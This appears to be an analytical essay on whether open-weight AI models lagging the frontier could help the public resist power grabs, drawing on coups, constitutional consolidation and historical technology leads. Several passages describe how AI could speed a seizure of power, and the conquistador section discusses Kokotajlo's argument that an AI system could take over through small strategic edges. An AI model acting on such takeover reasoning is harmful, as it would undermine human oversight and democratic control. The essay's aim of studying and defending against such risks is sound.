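In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with 53 per cent of the vote, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Orbán's government took office on 29 May. It put its own appointees in charge of regulating the media and reduced the Constitutional Court's powers. Parliament passed a new constitution in April 2011, about five weeks after receiving the draft, and it took effect on 1 January 2012. After changing the electoral system, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 with about 45 per cent of the vote.

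People dispute whether this was a power grab, because Fidesz won elections and opponents could still compete in them. Lawyers and European institutions examined its laws in detail as parliament passed them. Open-weight models could have helped smaller groups read bills on the day they appeared and explain them to voters. But Hungary's opposition was divided, and the European Union (EU) did not freeze large amounts of funding over the rule of law until 2022. Earlier analysis would have helped only if it had persuaded the opposition or the EU to act sooner.

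Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela on 2 February 1999 and had voters elect an assembly to write a new constitution. His campaign gave supporters lists of candidates so that they would not waste votes, while the opposition split its votes among many candidates. Chávez's side won over 90 per cent of the seats, far more than its share of the vote. Voters approved the new constitution on 15 December 1999. Better strategic analysis might have helped the opposition by showing how many seats it could lose if it did not coordinate its votes.

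In April 2002, military officers removed Venezuelan President Hugo Chávez and falsely announced that he had resigned. Once word spread that he had not, loyal soldiers and large crowds helped return him to office within about two days. In 2004, his allies expanded the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32, which gave them control of it.

Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, claimed victory in the July 2024 presidential election without publishing detailed results. Opposition volunteers collected tally sheets from over 80 per cent of polling stations and put them online, showing that their candidate had won about two-thirds of the vote. The evidence was strong, and a modest AI model could have helped to process it, but the army stayed loyal to Maduro, who began another term in January 2025.

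### When a new model would arrive in time

Let *C* be the consolidation time, *L* the lag, and *d* the time people need to put a new model to use. An open-weight model as good as the one the leader had at the start can help to prevent consolidation only if

C > L + d

Otherwise, opponents have to rely on weaker models, usually ones they already have. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 about a month after its release, so a month is a reasonable value of *d* for a capable technology company. A court would probably take longer. With *d* at one month, consolidation has to take more than 4 months if the lag is 3 months, more than 7 if it is 6, and more than 13 if it is 12.

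A three-month lag is close to the latest public measurement, while private tests plus the leader's head start suggest about a year. The table shows whether a model matching the leader's first one would have arrived in time if AI had existed in each case:

| Case | Period | Length | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Declaration of martial law to its end | 6 hours | No | No | No |
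| Germany | Hitler's appointment to the Enabling Act | 52 days | No | No | No |
| Peru | Dissolution of Congress to election of a new one | 7.6 months | Yes | Barely | No |
| Venezuela | Chávez's inauguration to approval of the constitution | 10.4 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hungary | Orbán's government taking office to the new constitution taking effect | 19 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results depend on when consolidation ended, which is often a matter of judgement. In South Korea, the attempt lasted only six hours before opponents reversed it, so consolidation was never completed. In Germany, Hindenburg could still have tried to dismiss Hitler until Hindenburg died in August 1934. Using that date would extend the period to 18 months and change all three answers to "yes". In Peru, Fujimori controlled the state within days. A new model could have helped opponents campaign in November,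 but it would have arrived far too late to save the old Congress. In Hungary and Venezuela, opponents kept contesting elections long after the new constitutions took effect.

With luck, people might also get a somewhat better open model sooner. If a new one comes out every 90 days and takes 30 days to put to use, there is about a 24 per cent chance that one would be ready within Germany's 52 days. It would still be weaker than the leader's model was at the start.

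Even when the answer is "yes", the leader would have newer models by then. Over the 19 months, Hungary's opposition would have become better at threshold tasks, such as analysing complicated bills, but not necessarily at contests.

### Preparation and execution

Yoon's attempt lasted six hours, but he spent much longer preparing it. He mentioned emergency action to a general in late December 2023. At a dinner in late March 2024, he reportedly told his defence minister and intelligence chief that he would soon declare martial law, and both objected. He met some of the eventual organisers about ten times from March, and replaced the defence minister in September.

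Prosecutors said Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang around October to provoke North Korea and create a pretext. An appeal court cut his prison sentence for this from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

Opponents who discover a plot early gain the time between the discovery and the first open move. If Yoon's opponents had learned of his plan in March, they would have had eight months, enough to benefit from new open models that trailed the frontier by three or six months. But opposition politicians first warned of martial law publicly in September, and the president's office called the claim groundless. They had about three months, less than the four they would have needed even with a three-month lag.

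An older model that finds evidence of a plot early can gain time for newer models to arrive. It would probably have found little here, because the clearest evidence was in private conversations. The ministers who objected at dinner could have done more by telling the Assembly. Singh also found that some plotters begin years ahead. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he describes plotters who convincingly presented their coup as a response to recent events, though they had started planning it long before.

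Other leaders prepare in the open. Hitler told a court in 1930 that he would take power legally and then reshape the state, more than two years before he became chancellor. The Social Democrats and Communists knew he was dangerous but never united against him. If open AI models had existed then, even with a one-year lag behind the frontier, new ones would have reached these parties before he took office, but the parties would still have had to agree to work together.

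With early warning, opponents can take practical steps that require little or no AI. A parliament can arrange a second meeting place and a secure way to vote remotely, and commanders can tell soldiers which orders would be illegal. These steps would be especially useful against a fast attempt, since there would be no time to organise them once it began.

### Whether AI would make it faster

AI could make preparation harder to notice by reducing the number of people involved. AI that plans the operation, drafts the decrees and picks out loyal officers could replace many of the plotters. If each plotter has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 79 per cent with 30 plotters and 14 per cent with three.

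AI could also speed up the seizure itself. Yoon's defence minister wanted the locations of 14 people he might arrest, and the military's counterintelligence chief had to ask the intelligence service for help. AI with access to phone and camera data might have found them in minutes. Soldiers hesitated at the Assembly, and robots might have removed its members in that time.

If AI made each of the slower attempts three times as fast, Hungary's would take a little over six months instead of 19, Venezuela's 3.5 instead of 10.4, and Peru's 2.5 instead of 7.6. With a three-month lag, a matching open model would then arrive in time only in Hungary.

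But much of the delay in these cases had little to do with planning or paperwork. Hitler's lawyers could have drafted the Enabling Act in an afternoon, but he still needed two-thirds of parliament to vote for it, and he used the fire, an election and weeks of intimidation to get those votes. Troops also have to travel, and officials have to decide whose orders to follow. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin within hours, but civil servants refused to work for their government, a general strike shut down the city, and the plotters gave up after four days.

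These limits would weaken if AI replaced soldiers and civil servants, although foreign governments could still refuse to recognise the new ruler.

A leader might also choose to move slowly even if AI made a faster attempt possible. Orbán never had to order soldiers to storm parliament, so he didn't risk their refusal, and each change he made seemed less alarming than martial law. A leader who copied him would avoid the kind of resistance Yoon faced, but would give opponents time to obtain better open-weight models.

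## Short technological leads in history

Several governments have had a powerful new weapon months or years before their rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but by 1949 the Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe and had its own bomb. If leaders usually gain so little from a short lead, a public whose AI models trail by months has less reason to worry. But other countries have used better weapons to win wars in weeks, and expeditions of a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires.

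### Few bombs and few bombers

The American monopoly lasted 1,505 days, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official count, while Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists more bombs for every year:

| Year | Official count | Gartner's count | Total power, official (megatons) |
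|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Both counts more than doubled in the last year, and the 1949 figures may include some bombs built after the Soviet test.

The bombs were also hard to use. According to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two a day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs in the 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. In a practice attack that General Curtis LeMay ordered late that year, about half of the bombing runs missed by more than 10,100 feet (3 kilometres), too far for a bomb like Hiroshima's to destroy the target.

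The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions and could have expanded to 320 within a month. In March 1949, by a British estimate, the western powers could have opposed them with about ten. American officials thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some estimates were two months.

American planners therefore expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry from bases such as Britain, and slowly build an army that could return. The Harmon Report, an official 1949 study of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might make the Soviet people more willing to fight (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The plan called for 133 bombs, more than twice the official stockpile at the end of 1948.

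### What the United States tried to gain

President Harry Truman expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The United States also wanted to stop other countries from building bombs. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, as Williams (2005) recounts. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

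Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own atomic programme while the Americans still had bombs. Baruch had toughened an earlier American proposal, which made it easier for the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to reject the plan as "a veiled monopoly", according to American Scientist. Truman had little room to offer better terms. News of Soviet atomic spying had made it "political suicide" to give up the monopoly on trust, according to Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, as reviewed in Times Higher Education. Negotiations dragged on until the Soviet test in 1949.

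Joseph Stalin also had an alternative to accepting American terms. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, which he told his scientists would "remove the great danger from us". Soviet progress was therefore one reason the United States couldn't make its lead permanent.

The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from confronting the United States either. On 24 June 1948, without waiting for their own bomb, the Soviets cut the land routes to the western-occupied part of Berlin, hoping to prevent the western powers from creating a West German state. Avey argues that fear of the American bomb still made the Soviets cautious. Western aircraft flew supplies into the city, and Soviet forces could have seriously disrupted the flights by jamming radar, but Soviet officials kept helping to manage air traffic. They also continued to allow food and coal in from the surrounding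 Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, having failed to prevent the new state.

Avey acknowledges little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb when they made decisions about Berlin. The argument relies on their well-documented general fear of the bomb and on behaviour consistent with that fear. Even if Avey is right, the bomb did more to discourage the Soviet Union from starting a war than to make it give up anything it already held, since Soviet troops stayed in Eastern Europe.

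### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. In 1947 a board that had studied atomic tests in the Pacific advised the American government to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. Gentile found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent this advice to Truman with the relevant passages in brackets so that he could consider them carefully. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war rather than attack immediately, hoping that the Soviet Union would then accept international control (Perkins 1994). Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* also counts Winston Churchill and the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, among those who wanted to exploit the advantage.

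Some of the boldest public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Matthews said the country should be willing to go even as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview and lost his job.

By then the government had rejected the idea in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper from April 1950. The paper estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that its army could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. It also warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, that many people in allied countries would doubt the war was just, and that a stable peace would then be hard to build.

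Historians disagree about which of these limits mattered most. A shortage of bombs explains the first three years well, but by April 1950 the United States had well over a hundred, and the National Security Council still thought they were not enough. Avey gives more weight to the Soviet army, which meant that even a successful atomic campaign would only begin a long war. *Containing the Atom* emphasises moral limits. It describes how officials such as Paul Nitze, who led the work on NSC 68, came to treat atomic weapons as unique and helped establish a tradition of not using them.

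Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs applied later ideas about deterrence to years when planners mainly wanted bombs to win a war. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor histories fully explain America's choices about nuclear weapons. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion of technological progress, thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage and chose not to press it.

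This dispute matters because someone trying to seize power with AI has already set aside the scruples that may have restrained Truman. The case is reassuring only to the extent that the other limits would have stopped a more ruthless president. In 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs and about 30 bombers able to carry them, they probably would have. By 1949 this is less clear. After the Soviet test, Stalin remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Soviet Union might have had one "tested" on it.

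### A lead that ended sooner than expected

Before its first test in August 1949, the Soviet bomb programme did little to restrain the United States, because most American officials thought it was years from success. Historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how badly they misjudged it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb. Many people who estimated five years in 1945 were still giving the same estimate several years later.

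Groves knew that the Americans controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project, and did not foresee how much Stalin would take from a ruined economy to build a bomb. Physicists with less secret information came closer to predicting the date of the first Soviet bomb.

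If American leaders had known how soon the Soviet Union would catch up, the supporters of preventive war might have persuaded more of them, so the Soviet Union benefited from hiding its progress. Developers of open-weight models reveal their progress when they publish, so a leading AI company can measure how fast they are catching up and act before its lead runs out.

The American lead in bombs kept growing after the monopoly ended. By the official count, the United States had 841 bombs in 1952, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 50. But 50 were enough to destroy many of the cities that the United States had promised to defend in Western Europe. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the common claim that having more nuclear weapons gave countries leverage in later crises, including the one over Cuba in 1962. If the paper is right, nuclear deterrence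 was closer to a threshold task than a contest, because the trailing country needed only enough bombs to make an attack too harmful to the attacker and didn't have to match the leader's arsenal.

### Battleships, poison gas and hydrogen bombs

In December 1906 the British navy put HMS *Dreadnought* into service. It was fast for a battleship and had ten heavy guns, whereas most older battleships had four. The first German ship of this type, the *Nassau*, entered service 34 months later, in October 1909. Britain built the *Dreadnought* to stay ahead of other navies that were already considering similar ships. But the design reduced the value of Britain's large fleet of older battleships, which gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms.

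British officials talked about destroying rival fleets before they became dangerous. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, they called this "Copenhagening", after Britain's attack on Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish navy. John Fisher, the admiral behind the *Dreadnought*, suggested doing it to Germany, and King Edward VII reportedly told him that he must be mad. Germany had no dreadnoughts at the time, so they can't have deterred Britain. Britain chose to keep building, and in 1914 it still had about 50% more dreadnoughts than Germany.

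Germany had a much shorter lead in poison gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards French lines. Thousands of defenders fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The German commanders had treated the attack largely as an experiment and had too few reserves ready to exploit it. Their troops also hesitated to follow the gas closely. They gained a few kilometres before Canadian and other troops closed the gap.

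British forces first released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, 156 days after the German chlorine attack at Ypres. By then Germany had lost most of its advantage, because Allied soldiers were using wet cloths within days and simple masks within weeks. The defence took much less time to build than the weapon. A defence against a new kind of hacking might also arrive before an open-weight model that can do the hacking, though software attacks can spread faster than soldiers can advance on foot.

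The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first on 1 November 1952. The device was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was the size of a small building, too large for any aircraft to carry. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. In November 1955, it tested one that worked on the same principle as the American device, dropping it from an aircraft.

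Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, relied on nuclear weapons largely to save money. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* reports that Eisenhower's government cut defence spending by about a quarter compared with the late Truman years. His campaign had promised to liberate Eastern Europe, but his government quickly abandoned the idea after an uprising in East Germany in June 1953. At that time, only the United States had tested a hydrogen device. But the Soviet Union had ordinary atomic bombs and a large army, so its earlier progress was probably an important restraint on the United States.

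### Better weapons that did decide wars

Prussian soldiers loaded their rifle, the needle gun, from the back and could fire it about five times a minute, even lying down. Austrian soldiers usually had to stand to push each bullet down the barrel, and fired about twice a minute. When the two countries went to war in June 1866, Austrian infantry charged with bayonets and suffered heavy losses. At Königgrätz on 3 July, Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, roughly half of them as prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000. The fighting ended within seven weeks, and Prussia replaced Austria as the leading power in Germany.

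Prussia had adopted the needle gun in 1841. Austria knew about it before the war and could have copied it, but thought that soldiers with such a gun would waste ammunition. Once the war began, it was too late to switch. The gun was only part of the reason Prussia won. Austria had better artillery, but Prussia used railways to bring its armies together and had a more capable general staff. France then adopted a better rifle than the needle gun, but still lost to Prussia in the war of 1870.

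The advantage was far greater at Omdurman in Sudan on 2 September 1898. About 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener faced about 50,000 followers of the Mahdist state, who charged across open ground. By Lanchester's square law, each of Kitchener's soldiers had to be about four times as effective as an opponent for the two sides to be evenly matched. Kitchener's force had modern rifles, artillery, gunboats and machine guns. About 11,000 Mahdists died, compared with 48 people on Kitchener's side, a ratio of roughly 230 to 1.

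Hiram Maxim invented his machine gun 14 years before Kitchener's army used it against the Mahdists at Omdurman, Sudan, in 1898. The Mahdists had taken Khartoum in 1885, but Kitchener returned with far more firepower and a new railway to supply his army. The Mahdists had captured some modern weapons but had no industry that could replace or improve them, so more time wouldn't have allowed them to catch up.

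### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small group can conquer a large region without an overwhelming technological lead. He was responding to people who thought that an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and defeated the Aztec Empire in two years. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured the emperor. In the early sixteenth century, Afonso de Albuquerque used a small Portuguese fleet to seize key ports around the Indian Ocean, though some of his opponents had similar technology.

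Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the European conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also planned better and were better at judging whom they could deceive. He attributes this to experience, since Pizarro had learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades. An AI system might similarly win by giving slightly better advice to one side in a human conflict.

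The main objection is that European diseases explain much of the conquerors' success. One critic argued that an empire that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and hardly functions as a state. Kokotajlo replied that disease could not have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 per cent. He had described the conquerors as taking over regions 10,000 times their size, and a 90 per cent reduction still leaves a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If disease destroyed 99.9 per cent of an empire's strength, however, the ratio falls to 10 to 1, and victory by a better-armed force is much less surprising.

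The timing of the epidemics gives some support to both sides. Cortés had already taken the Aztec ruler hostage when smallpox arrived in 1520, but he captured the capital only after the epidemic. In Peru, disease probably killed an emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's sons fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo's best answer is Afonso, because disease didn't help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. But Afonso captured trading ports rather than large inland states, and Portuguese ships and guns were particularly useful against ports. For a time, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped the qualification after reading several histories. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he also said that his overall opinion had not changed.

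Local allies mattered at least as much as disease. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many of these allies wanted to be free of Aztec rule. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with them and took over the whole region. Cortés didn't have to be stronger than all the peoples of Mexico combined, because they never united against him.

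The East India Company did something similar in Bengal in 1757. At the Battle of Plassey, Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000, but he had secretly persuaded one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold his troops back. The company made Mir Jafar ruler, and eight years later it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. This is an unusually close precedent for a company taking over a state, and it depended more on secret deals than on technology.

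If Kokotajlo is right about strategy, that is worrying for people with slightly weaker AI, because strategy is a contest. But some of what the conquistadors' victims didn't know was simple and old. In 1532, Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, 13 years after Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler hostage. Atahualpa almost certainly knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Even a plain account more than a decade old might have kept him away from the meeting.

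### What separates the two groups

| Case | Length of the lead | What the leader gained | What restrained the leader | Whether the rival's progress was a restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945–49 | 4 years | Soviet caution, but no lasting control of the technology | Few bombs, the Soviet army, reluctance to attack first | Hardly, until the 1949 test |
| *Dreadnought*, 1906–09 | 34 months | A head start in a new arms race | Reluctance to start a war | No |
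| Poison gas, 1915 | 5 months | A few kilometres of ground | Too few reserves, then masks | Yes, mainly in defence |
| Hydrogen bombs, 1952–55 | 9 months or 3 years | Cheaper deterrence | Soviet atomic bombs and army | Yes |
| Needle gun, 1866 | 25 years | Victory in seven weeks | Austria's better artillery, to some extent | No |
| Omdurman, 1898 | At least 14 years | Control of Sudan | Distance and supplies | No |
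| Mexico and Peru, 1519–33 | Centuries for some technologies | Two empires | Few soldiers and a need for local allies | No |
| Indian Ocean ports, 1507–15 | Decades of experience; smaller in weapons | Control of key ports | Few soldiers and ships | To some extent |

None of the leads that lasted less than five years allowed the leader to dominate its rivals. The decisive leads had generally lasted much longer, because the other side couldn't catch up or hadn't tried. This is encouraging if AI progresses about as fast as older technologies did. But if AI compresses decades of progress into months, as Kokotajlo thinks it might, a lead of a few months could be more like Britain's at Omdurman than America's nuclear lead in 1945.

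The losers in the decisive cases also had little time to adapt once the fighting began. Austria needed months or years to buy new rifles, but the war lasted only seven weeks. By contrast, the British and French armies lost ground at Ypres but kept fighting long enough to get masks and then gas. The Soviet Union also had time to adapt, because nobody attacked it for four years.

The weaker side's existing strengths also made a large difference. The Soviet army could threaten Western Europe without an atomic bomb, and Soviet industry could eventually produce one. The Mahdists had courage and numbers, but neither helped much against machine guns. Winners usually had other advantages besides a new weapon, such as Prussia's railways or Cortés's alliances. At Ypres, Germany was willing to use its new weapon but had not planned how to follow up if it worked.

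### How well these cases fit AI

Most of the rivals that caught up were states, with armies, factories and secret services. A public with open-weight models has none of these unless a government is on its side, so history is a better guide to one state's attempt to dominate others than to a company's or president's attempt to take over a country. Governments that trail in AI can still threaten armed retaliation, as the Soviet Union could in 1948. Journalists and opposition parties can't, and in that respect they are more like the Mahdists.

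The rivals also built their own weapons, although the Soviet Union learned a lot from spies. Users of open-weight models, by contrast, depend on a few companies to keep releasing them. But anyone with enough computers can run a released model within weeks, whereas the Soviet Union needed a crash programme and four years to match the American atomic bomb.

Most of these leads were in a single weapon. Having an atomic bomb or a needle gun didn't help its owners invent the next weapon any faster. A lead in AI could keep growing, because AI could speed up research, including research into many kinds of weapons at once. There is no close historical parallel for that. The nearest may be the industrial lead behind the machine guns at Omdurman, and that lead was decisive.

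The choice of cases can also bias the result. These eight are famous, and people remember leads that won a dramatic victory or ended in an arms race better than those that made little difference. Kokotajlo answered the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that his three conquerors came from the same small part of Europe within a few decades, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But that also makes them closer to one case than three. Counting each conquest separately, or leaving out colonial wars, would change the share of decisive leads without any change in the evidence about AI.
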